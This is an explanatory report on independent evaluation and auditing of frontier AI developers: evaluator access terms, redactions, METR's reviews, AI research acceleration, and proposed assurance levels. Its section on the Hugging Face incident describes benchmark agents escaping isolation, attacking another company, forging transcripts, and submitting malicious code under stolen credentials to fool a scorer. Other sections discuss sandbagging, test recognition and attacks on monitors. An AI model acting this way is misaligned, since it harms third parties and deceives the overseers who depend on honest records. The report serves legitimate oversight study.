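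A developer with the right to approve a report can block it without disputing any particular finding, and the public may never learn that the report existed. A developer with only the right to redact can remove parts of the report, but the rest is published. Anthropic and OpenAI gave up the right of approval reluctantly. Reuters learned in October that both had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

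Under its current terms, METR can publish its view of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can remove only information in the agreed categories. METR can say publicly that a redaction went too far, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. Readers can't judge who is right in such a dispute, but a developer that redacts too much will at least face a public complaint from the evaluator. This right already matters, since Anthropic redacted important evidence from METR's work in November.

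OpenAI has promised Apollo that it won't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But it can still ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind a conclusion if that evidence is confidential. Readers might then have to take the published conclusion largely on trust. The agreement allows Apollo to explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Apollo calls this kind of right "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of the pilot.

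Transluce faces a stricter limit, because it can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found that a released model and an internal-only model both deceived their users, the public would read only about the released one, while the complete findings would go to the Safety and Security Committee. That is better than nothing, because the committee has some authority over the company, but it is also part of the organisation being assessed. If Apollo is right that some of the most severe risks arise during internal use, this limit prevents publication of the results that outsiders most need.

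### What evaluators are asking for

In October 2026, METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff in private, publish assessments promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on their access. For experiments on unreleased models, METR wanted roughly the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions would have, including the training code and the company's tools for simulating the situations in which the models work.

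METR's proposal for an alignment assessment was also broad. It would have surveyed the ways a developer's AI agents misbehave, to understand the worst they could plausibly do. According to thezvi, METR also wanted to analyse incidents inside the company, and used the Hugging Face attack as its example. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its November announcement that the assessment it had agreed with METR was "less expansive". Within the one training run it covers, METR can set its own priorities and choose its experiments, so it can look for failures that OpenAI hasn't thought of. But it can't conclude much about the company's other models or how staff handle incidents.

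A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, is supposed to be broader, though the two sides still have to agree on its scope. It would build on an exercise that METR published in October. One employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to catch misbehaving agents, and found several new weaknesses. The exercise suggests that a limited assignment can still be useful if it addresses a narrow question.

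Evaluators have also started to standardise how they report their working conditions. The AI Evaluator Forum publishes AEF-1, a standard for the minimum conditions evaluators should work under. Transluce plans to use it to document its own conditions in its final report on OpenAI. If other evaluators do the same, readers will be able to compare assessments that now use phrases like "deep access" to mean very different things. OpenAI has used that phrase for what it gives its assessors. Goodfire has used it too, but Mother Jones points out that Goodfire's terms are the vaguest of the four.

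AEF-1 comes from evaluators, so it can't oblige a developer to grant anything. An evaluator could refuse work that falls below the minimum, but only a few companies have frontier models to test, so it would have few alternatives. Transluce accepted OpenAI's terms and published them, which seems reasonable for a six-week pilot. It plans to do a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027, although the two sides haven't finalised the details.

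### Why developers hold things back

Developers have good reasons for some of these limits. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of the company's training and computing power. Anthropic's solution is to show evaluators more than it can show the public and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

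Companies also have reason to worry about information reaching rivals. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, and METR does work with OpenAI. Even an honest evaluator could pass something on, because someone who has seen how one company solved a problem can't forget it when another company asks for advice. Anthropic says it will generally try to share even the architecture, after internal approval, when an assessment really needs it.

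The hardest disputes are about information that is both a trade secret and evidence of risk, a person familiar with past negotiations told Reuters. To judge how quickly a company's models will become more dangerous, an evaluator needs to know how much computing power goes into them and what new training methods the company has found. Competitors want the same information, so a rule that sorts information into "secret" and "safety-relevant" cannot settle these disputes. Letting the evaluator see the information and publish only a conclusion is probably the best available compromise, but readers then have to trust the evaluator's judgement on the points they would most like to check.

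OpenAI also wants time to fix faults before evaluators publish them. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company listed this among seven principles for assessors in September. Security researchers commonly accept such delays because attackers can exploit a published weakness until someone fixes it. The argument is weaker for other findings. For example, attackers gain nothing from an early report that a company skipped a safety test it had promised to run. A delay of several months could also make a finding useless because developers replace their models so quickly, which is presumably why METR asks for timely publication.

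None of this explains very well why OpenAI needs to choose whom Apollo talks to. Apollo's staff have already agreed to keep secrets, and OpenAI can redact their report. Anthropic has similar secrets and rivals, yet it encourages its employees to talk to METR. Unless OpenAI is unusually vulnerable, this suggests that a developer can protect its secrets without a list of approved interviewees.

### Keeping evaluators secure

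A developer that gives outsiders access to its systems also takes on their security problems. The key that attackers stole from METR in 2026 worked only for public models. A key to an unreleased model without safeguards would have been much more valuable to a thief, so the same lapse could do far more harm as evaluators get deeper access.

One precaution is to keep sensitive material off the evaluator's own machines. Transluce's staff will use devices and infrastructure that OpenAI provides on its premises, and Apollo's will also work on OpenAI's equipment. Casper and colleagues suggested arrangements of this kind in 2024. They argued that technical, physical and legal safeguards together could give auditors deep access without much risk of a leak, so that an auditor could work with the weights without holding a copy. But a company that owns the computers may be able to see what its assessors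 search for and which files they open, so an employee who wants to pass something on in confidence would be unwise to do it on those computers.

Evaluators can also keep one team's work confidential from the rest of their staff. The METR team at Anthropic works under binding confidentiality agreements, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets from the rest of METR, including anyone who works on OpenAI. It also means that METR's other experts can't check the team's reasoning in detail, which is a real loss for such a small organisation.

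Both evaluators and developers' own systems can be weak points in security. According to a headline on the news site that published EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), the Financial Times reported in early December that Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems were highly vulnerable to hackers working for states. If so, keeping outsiders away from the models improves security less than developers might hope.

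### "Employee-like access"

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Most criticism of the November agreements compares them with that promise. Von Arx noted that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, the messaging tool where employees discuss their work. She asked people to imagine being an employee who had no Slack and could discuss company information only with approved colleagues. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

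A company may have legitimate reasons to keep outsiders out of parts of its Slack, which presumably contains a lot of personal and commercial information. But Slack messages would also show an evaluator what staff thought of a safety decision when they made it, whereas official documents usually record only the final decision.

Thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors and their planned work, but also pointed out that none of the assignments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, called the September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's assurance work, responded to such criticism by saying that the company was giving assessors deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking its safety claims. OpenAI also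 told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

In December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained publicly that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give, and said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued. Chen said that the assessors have access to OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo can ask for more.

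Both men could be right about the facts, since the largest run is a lot of material but only one part of one model's training. Apollo needs enough evidence to assess the four claims it agreed to assess. Access to the run could be enough to judge whether that run rewarded subversion, but it can't show that models have never attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them, because that evidence is in the records of internal use. Nightingale considers the access "insufficient" and expects that Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

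Neither side has named a specific request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't yet tell where the limit is. Apollo plans to publish two reports, one on what the training rewarded and one on evaluations, internal use and detectability. Each is supposed to list the questions Apollo couldn't assess.

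## What have outside evaluations found, and what can they not show?

METR has produced much of the public, detailed work by outside evaluators. It sometimes checked an argument that a developer had already written and sometimes gathered the evidence itself.

### A second opinion on sabotage

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a trial version of what became its risk reports. In it, Anthropic argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage, meaning harmful things a model does on its own initiative. The report covered nine ways this could happen, such as planting hidden flaws in code or corrupting the training data of a later model. Anthropic supported its argument with three general claims: Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complicated tasks, it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and it probably had no dangerous goals that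 lasted from one conversation to the next.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) graded each claim separately on whether Anthropic had supplied enough information and whether the reasoning held. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions that the argument depended on, and to say whether any employee had blown the whistle over the report. METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection, which slightly reduced its confidence, was that Opus 4 might reason towards bad ends "instinctually", without writing anything down.

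METR's review led to a better public report, though it publicly revealed no hidden danger. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 and 3, partly because Anthropic had revised its report. METR also described what kinds of information Anthropic had removed from the public version and said the removals were reasonable, which readers could only have guessed from the redacted report.

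However, METR couldn't publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist, and Anthropic had prepared much of the evidence METR used. METR said at the time that its methods would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review. The fact that the two agreed carries some weight if Anthropic was honest. There is no sign that it wasn't, but the review was poorly suited to detecting dishonesty.

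METR (2026) did the same in March for Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It reviewed the February version and a revised March version, and explained how its assessments of the two differed.

### Four companies at once

A review of one company's report can't show whether other companies have the same problem. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, METR examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks in February and March. It studied whether the AI agents the companies used internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission.

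METR organised the evidence by asking what harm the agents could do (means), whether they might attempt it (motive) and whether an attempt could succeed (opportunity). It sent each company a private report, then concluded in the public one that agents at the time could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but couldn't have made them very hard to shut down.

The assessment covered companies and the models they had at the time, whether or not they were about to release one. METR intends to repeat it periodically and tentatively planned the next round for late 2026. Periodic assessments are better suited to the dangers of internal use than testing before each release.

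METR's report mainly added breadth to what the companies had said. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, for example by making up results or trying to cover their tracks. Some of this material was already public, in system cards and elsewhere, but a reader of one system card might have thought an incident was just one company's bad luck.

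The four companies took part voluntarily, and any of them could have withdrawn without the public hearing about it, so readers can't know whether a fifth company started and then left. METR also avoided encouraging safety comparisons between the four, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly supported nor very relevant. METR disclosed all this and explained that its work depends on good relationships with the companies. The report is therefore decent evidence that the problem exists across the industry, but nearly useless for deciding which company handles it worst.

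### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. Each task was a capture-the-flag exercise in which the agent had to break into software through one particular weakness. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructed what had happened from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of what agents did and thought.

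OpenAI had reported in July that the agents broke in to steal the benchmark's solutions, according to The Decoder. The investigators concluded instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the weakness they had to use didn't let anyone in. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained the wrong way.

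As far as the investigators understand, OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the agents could have handed in their flags and passed. This changes what a developer should do to prevent a repeat, because better protection for the answers wouldn't have stopped agents that already had them.

The investigation covered what the agents did, how they worked together, what reasons they gave and whether they hid anything. It did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, or how training had produced the behaviour. METR had proposed in July that outside investigators of such incidents should be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. But Wijk and colleagues couldn't run the main model, an internal one that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated it and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The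 investigators could therefore describe what the agents were trying to do at the time, but not why OpenAI had ended up with a model that behaved this way.

The team also relied on AI agents for much of the analysis. These were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, run on about $400,000 worth of free credits. This was a problem because, as Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) points out, Sol had itself taken part in the hacking. The team noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but wasn't confident that it would have caught them.

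The team did find a case where Sol's summary was too generous. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent-looking description, and the summary failed to make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the team asked a second Sol agent to review the episode, its review suggested that the first agent's summary might have sounded too worrying, since the other agents had approved of the plan. The descriptions of agents' motives deserve less confidence than the basic counts because they depend much more on this sort of judgement.

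Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

### How much AI is speeding up Anthropic

If AI models help a company build better models, which then help it even more, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them. Outsiders can't easily tell whether this has begun, because the evidence is inside the companies.

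Anthropic addressed the question in its February 2026 risk report, relying partly on a survey of how staff used its model. In May, METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the risk because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty people have in answering such questions accurately. METR had already seen this difficulty in a randomised trial of early-2025 tools (METR, 2025), in which experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI but believed it had made them faster.

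In its next risk report, published in August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). By then METR had begun its own assessment, which ran from 12 August to 29 October. According to extracts in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR received test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and the efficiency of training methods, staff surveys, internal documents, and about 15 interviews. Two of the Anthropic researchers who knew most about the subject met METR's team often.

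The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR found that this number had risen 1.9 times as fast for Anthropic's models since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers only the statistical uncertainty in the index. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

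METR could not have got this result from public models alone. Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty. The extra models matter more for the shape of the curve, because they make it hard to argue that Anthropic made one jump with Mythos and then continued at the old pace. As thezvi notes, someone looking only at released models could argue this.

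Establishing that AI caused the acceleration is harder. METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply increased its training compute faster than before. It guessed that AI accounts for around 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists human researchers and rarely does important work alone, though there were signs that this would change soon.

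In informal polls on Slack, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered this very weak evidence. The respondents hadn't thought about their answers for long, and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. A researcher who codes 12 times as fast may still have to wait a week for an experiment to finish.

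The estimate of a doubling could be wrong in either direction. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like acceleration. The index also favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and Anthropic's models may have improved less on everything else. On the other hand, progress could speed up further as AI takes over more of the research. METR found no obstacle, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that seemed likely to stop Anthropic's progress within the next 12 months. But its understanding of these obstacles changed several times during the assessment, and it wasn't confident in the conclusion.

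METR's findings are more persuasive because its team had not expected to find much and changed their minds after seeing the evidence. Ryan Greenblatt, who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible obstacles. It had also turned down a few of METR's requests for data. METR wrote that the public must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

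Thezvi infers that METR published only the part of its argument it could show, and that the full case is stronger. That may be right, since METR said the unpublished evidence informed its conclusions. But METR also reported that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret the internal data, so someone else who saw it might be less convinced. The published evidence supports the index result reasonably well. Readers have to take the claims about causes and obstacles on trust, and those claims matter most for predicting what happens next.

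On the same day, METR published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report. METR had seen the public and private versions of the report and other internal data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR could not say by how much because of the redactions.

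The two documents contradict each other less than "not yet twice" and "about twice" suggest. Anthropic compared its research with what it would achieve without AI, while METR compared the growth of test scores with their growth in earlier years. Anthropic also finished training two of the unreleased models after the August report came out, or shortly before. But METR's criticism was about the acceleration at the time, so the later models can't explain all of it. This is the clearest case here of an evaluator telling the public that a developer's published account of a risk was too mild.

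Anthropic didn't dispute the main result. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He thought explaining what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster, increasing the danger. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he also promised an analysis of where Anthropic stood against its own safety policy.

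Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that Anthropic had already crossed that policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

McCandlish's argument is a good reason not to publish the evidence, but it doesn't justify keeping the evidence from everyone. A second evaluator could check METR's reasoning under the same confidentiality rules, and thezvi suggests that Congress should demand the full report.

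### Abilities that a test doesn't bring out

All these cases depend on an estimate of what a model can do. Such estimates are more likely to be too low than too high, because a model that fails a task might have succeeded with better elicitation.

Anthropic wrote, for example, that Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that took more than tens of minutes. In its 2025 review, METR thought the model might still do hour-long software tasks reliably inside an expensive enough system, perhaps one that ran it a thousand times and took the most common answer. METR didn't consider this dangerous in Opus 4, because the method would be costly and impractical, and an hour's work was still far short of what serious sabotage would require. With a stronger model or much cheaper computing, the same gap in the testing could matter.

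A model might also fail on purpose, which is called sandbagging. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 would have little reason to do this, since people give more freedom to a model that seems capable, and so more chances for sabotage. METR disagreed, saying that a model with bad intentions might prefer to avoid attention and wait for a better opportunity. Anthropic also argued that training the model to be reliable would have made deliberate failure difficult. METR replied that if this training had concentrated on short tasks, the model could still sandbag on long ones.

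Tests can also become too easy to measure what a model can do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR found Claude Mythos Preview could handle software tasks of at least 16 hours, close to the limit of what METR's existing tasks could measure. Once a model completes nearly everything in a test, a much better model gets nearly the same score. Evaluators then need longer tasks, and skilled people have to spend days on each one to calibrate it.

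### Models that recognise a test

Reading a model's reasoning is a good way to catch complicated plans, because current models usually have to write those out. It is less reliable for detecting evaluation awareness, because a model may not need to write anything out to recognise that it is being tested. METR objected to Anthropic's 2025 argument on the grounds that recognising a test isn't complicated.

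The agents that attacked Hugging Face show a cruder version of the problem. They knew they were being evaluated, and they spent much of their effort making their records look right to a scorer. This included working on ways to forge the transcript, which evaluators normally treat as the record of what happened. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained some falsified entries, all of them small experiments. The investigators found no case of an agent successfully deleting the evidence of what it had done, though they couldn't rule it out.

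Some researchers think that the field reads too much into such behaviour. *Lessons from a Chimp*, a 2025 paper by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, many of them from the AI Security Institute, compares research on scheming with the ape-language studies of the 1970s. Several teams had taught apes to sign and reported that the apes were learning language. Herbert Terrace, who ran one of these projects with a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, later reviewed the video recordings and found that Nim was mostly copying signs his teachers had just made. The paper argues that studies of scheming have the same weaknesses: researchers rely on too many striking anecdotes, too readily credit the subject with human traits, and have no clear theory of what they are looking for.

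Testers can reply that many of their experiments have a more modest aim. Apollo's 2024 study, for example, tested only whether models were capable of scheming when strongly pushed. A contrived situation is fine for that purpose, just as a crash test is useful even though people don't normally drive into concrete blocks. The reply fails when people cite the result as evidence of how often models scheme in ordinary use, as readers of headlines often do.

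The Hugging Face incident has strengthened the testers' case. Nobody told those agents to attack another company, and many recognised that it was outside their task and did it anyway. The evidence is also much more than an anecdote, because there are thousands of messages to count and classify. But the warning about human traits still applies. Mother Jones quotes one METR researcher describing the agents as a "complex mini-society" and an Anthropic researcher admiring their "rational sacrifice". Those phrases may be apt, but they are interpretations, partly of summaries that another AI had written.

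### From the test to real use

A model that scores well may not be useful in practice. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* quotes METR's finding that AI agents in early 2025 often wrote working code that nobody could use as it stood, because it lacked proper tests or was badly written. An automatic scorer that checks only whether code runs would have counted it as a success. Models have improved a lot since then, but the problem remains wherever evaluators can check only part of what makes work good. METR limited its claim about Anthropic to well-specified tasks for the same reason.

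Agents can also be more dangerous in real use than in tests, because evaluators usually study one agent at a time. The agents on OpenAI's message board divided the work among themselves, and some took risks with their own tasks to get information for the rest. Wijk and colleagues found that this let the agents reach milestones that none could have reached alone. A test of a single agent would not have shown this, however well the evaluators had drawn out its abilities.

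### Testing in a hurry

Some errors come from a lack of time. OpenAI first invited the Hugging Face investigators for two days at the end of July. They had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen that way is bound to contain a lot of intrusion, and the investigators could learn little from it about what the other agents were doing. After they noted the gaps in their data, OpenAI invited them back and in mid-August supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, selected by whether the agent had used the message board.

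The investigators learned only on that third visit that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was the name of an agent and not, as they had thought, the first phase of a project. This agent had organised much of the effort to fool the scorer and had handed out hundreds of assignments to other agents, so the mistake obscured who was in charge. Errors by the investigators' AI assistants had also persisted, including one that left a large amount of data out of an early chart. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the investigators could not have corrected any of this before they published.

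## What could an audit or certificate of an AI developer attest?

Suppose a developer says its new model cannot substantially help a novice attack a network. A bank, or an insurer that covers the bank, would want someone independent to confirm this. Accountants call such confirmation "assurance" and have strict rules about when anyone may offer it.

### The parts of an assurance engagement

An assurance engagement on the network claim would have these parts:

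- The responsible party answers for the thing under examination. Here it is the developer.
- The practitioner is the independent auditor who gathers evidence and reaches a conclusion.
- The intended users are those who will rely on the conclusion, here the bank and the insurer. ICAEW's *The five elements*, a guide from an English accountants' institute, requires at least one user other than the responsible party.
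- The subject matter is the model, together with the safeguards the developer releases with it.
- The criteria are the benchmarks for judging the model.
- The evidence is whatever the auditor uses to reach a conclusion, such as test scores, logs and interviews.
- The report gives the auditor's opinion and the basis for it.

The hardest part is setting the criteria. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), a local edition of the international standard for assurance on anything other than past financial results, requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. "Substantially help a novice" doesn't meet these requirements until someone defines who counts as a novice, what kind of network they attack, and how much help is substantial. A usable criterion might be that people with no security training take over a specified simulated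 network at most ten percentage points more often with the model than with a search engine. People could dispute the ten-point threshold, but two auditors would at least be checking the same thing.

An auditor can offer two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then gives a positive opinion that the claim is correct in all important respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts more risk, and reports only that they found nothing to suggest the claim was materially wrong. If the developer says that a second team rechecks its hacking scores, an auditor giving reasonable assurance must do more than ask staff to find out whether the rechecks happen.

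In financial work, an audit gives reasonable assurance and a review gives limited assurance, according to the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Framework for Assurance Engagements* (2022). Writers on AI use these terms differently. For example, *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" for a check on a system's results, usually after release, and "assurance" for a broader examination that includes the development process.

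Unless the law obliges practitioners to accept an engagement, ISAE 3000 also requires them to decline it if the criteria are unsuitable, if they don't expect to get the evidence they need, or if they believe the client's restrictions will leave them unable to give an opinion. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI isn't an assurance engagement, but if it were, an accountant who expected to reach no conclusion, as Nightingale does, would have had to decline it.

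### What frontier AI auditing would cover

Brundage and colleagues want something similar for AI developers, which they call frontier AI auditing. A third party with deep and secure access to non-public information would rigorously verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, founded a non-profit called AVERI to promote such audits. Its funders include the AI Underwriting Company and employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. The AI Underwriting Company certifies and insures AI products, so it would gain from more demand for audits.

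The audits would cover four categories of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models and data or tampering with them, and harms that emerge from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. Brundage and colleagues checked this list against the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. The list covered all of them except those that caused only minor harm or involved non-frontier systems, such as self-driving cars. This is a reasonable check for everyday harms, but past incidents can't show whether the list covers disasters that haven't happened yet. The proposal leaves out slow changes in society, such as people losing skills they hand over to AI, and concentrates on models whose weights the developer keeps private.

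The auditors would examine the whole company because a true finding about one model can mislead. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error". Suppose an auditor has confirmed the network claim for a developer's main public model. The developer may also supply a business partner with a preview that has weaker filters, or connect the public model to new tools a week later. The model may refuse to plan an attack in a single conversation but carry one out when somebody builds it into an agent that works through many small steps. A thief who copies the weights from a badly guarded server can run the model with no filters. Thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier companies.

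Auditors would therefore look at computing hardware and governance as well as at models and the systems around them. Training a large model takes a lot of computing power, so if the developer can't account for how some of its hardware was used, there may be a model the auditor doesn't know about. Governance includes who approves a release and who wrote the documents the auditor is reading. An auditor who knows what pressures those writers were under can better judge how far to trust what they wrote.

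### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can see | Rough cost | What the auditor can't rule out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through its interface, with filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; practice that departs from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
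| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals; samples of logs and training data; records of computing use, decisions and incidents; staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Problems in anything the auditor didn't sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full; training data; any system, process or decision; internal messages about safety | Several million dollars a year | Tampered monitoring; collusion among several parties; compromised hardware supplies |
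| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Evasion methods unknown to the experts; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

The costs are rough estimates. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They concede that some other industries wouldn't call AAL-1 an audit. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first examples of AAL-1.

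The January 2026 paper projected that AAL-2 would become feasible by the middle of the year. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic had several features of AAL-2, including staff interviews and access to internal documents. But it addressed only one question about the company, and Anthropic withheld some data, so it probably falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2. The paper also estimated, with uncertainty about both dates, that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if significant investment began soon after publication. AAL-4 is intended for situations like an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat.

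### One claim at each level

To check the claim about novices and networks, an auditor working at AAL-1 might have three weeks. It would run the model on simulated networks, with the filters on and off, and try to persuade it to bypass its safeguards. Three weeks is probably too short to recruit novices and watch them work, since the biology trial described earlier needed eight weeks of laboratory sessions. The auditor would have to infer what novices could do from what the model did, or rely on the developer's own trial. It would also have to trust that the model it tested was the one the developer was selling. It could then report that it had found no evidence of substantial help to novices in three weeks of testing. That would reassure the bank about little beyond obvious problems.

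At AAL-2, the auditor would have several months and could run its own trial. It could also repeat some of the developer's tests and read the logs, where it might find that the developer ran three trials and published the most flattering one. Access to some of the model's internals would help it look for sandbagging. It could compare statistical patterns in the outputs to check that the public was getting the model it had tested. It would also read the release checklist and ask staff whether anyone had skipped a step. But if one large customer had a version with looser filters, and the auditor hadn't sampled it, the auditor would miss the difference.

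An AAL-3 auditor would know about that customer because it would see every major training run and deployment as it happened, for years. It could withdraw its opinion when the developer connected the model to a network scanner. The insurer could rely on such an opinion for most purposes. The opinion could still be wrong if a determined developer interfered with the monitoring itself, or if the safeguards had a weakness that nobody in the industry had noticed.

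AAL-4 assumes that the developer is trying to cheat. Separate teams would inspect data centres at short notice, test samples of hardware for tampering, and offer rewards to employees who report computing power that the company hasn't accounted for. They would be looking for something like a small, secret training run that produced a version of the model for hacking.

The higher levels mostly add protection against the developer hiding, overlooking or changing something. They do less to protect against a poor test. Suppose students who spend eight weeks on a simulated network behave quite differently from a criminal who spends a year on a real one. An AAL-4 auditor could establish beyond reasonable doubt that the developer had measured the students correctly, but the bank could still be in danger. Brundage and colleagues ask auditors to check that tests resemble real use, though nobody learns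 how to build such a test just by getting more access.

### What today's certificates cover

Companies can already buy certificates for AI, but these attest much less. Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, for instance, covers only its management of AI, and a well-managed company can still release a bad system. Shea Brown of the auditing firm BABL AI gives the example of a company with excellent governance documents whose hiring model produces biased results (*We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, 2026).

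AIUC-1, a standard that the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025, comes closer to testing behaviour. It applies to AI agents that businesses use, for instance to answer customers' questions. Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm that carries out the assessments, says that an outside auditor reviews the agent's code, configuration and logs, while AIUC tests the agent with thousands of hostile prompts. The standard covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, privacy and effects on society, according to Schellman (2026). The process starts with choosing which agents to include, usually the riskiest, and takes most organisations four to eight weeks, the Cloud Security Alliance reports.

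Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI agents to accounting firms, has an AIUC-1 certificate, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a SOC 2 report (an accountant's report on a company's controls over data). Together these give a customer decent evidence that the company manages its AI systematically and protects client data, and that its agents withstood many known attacks.

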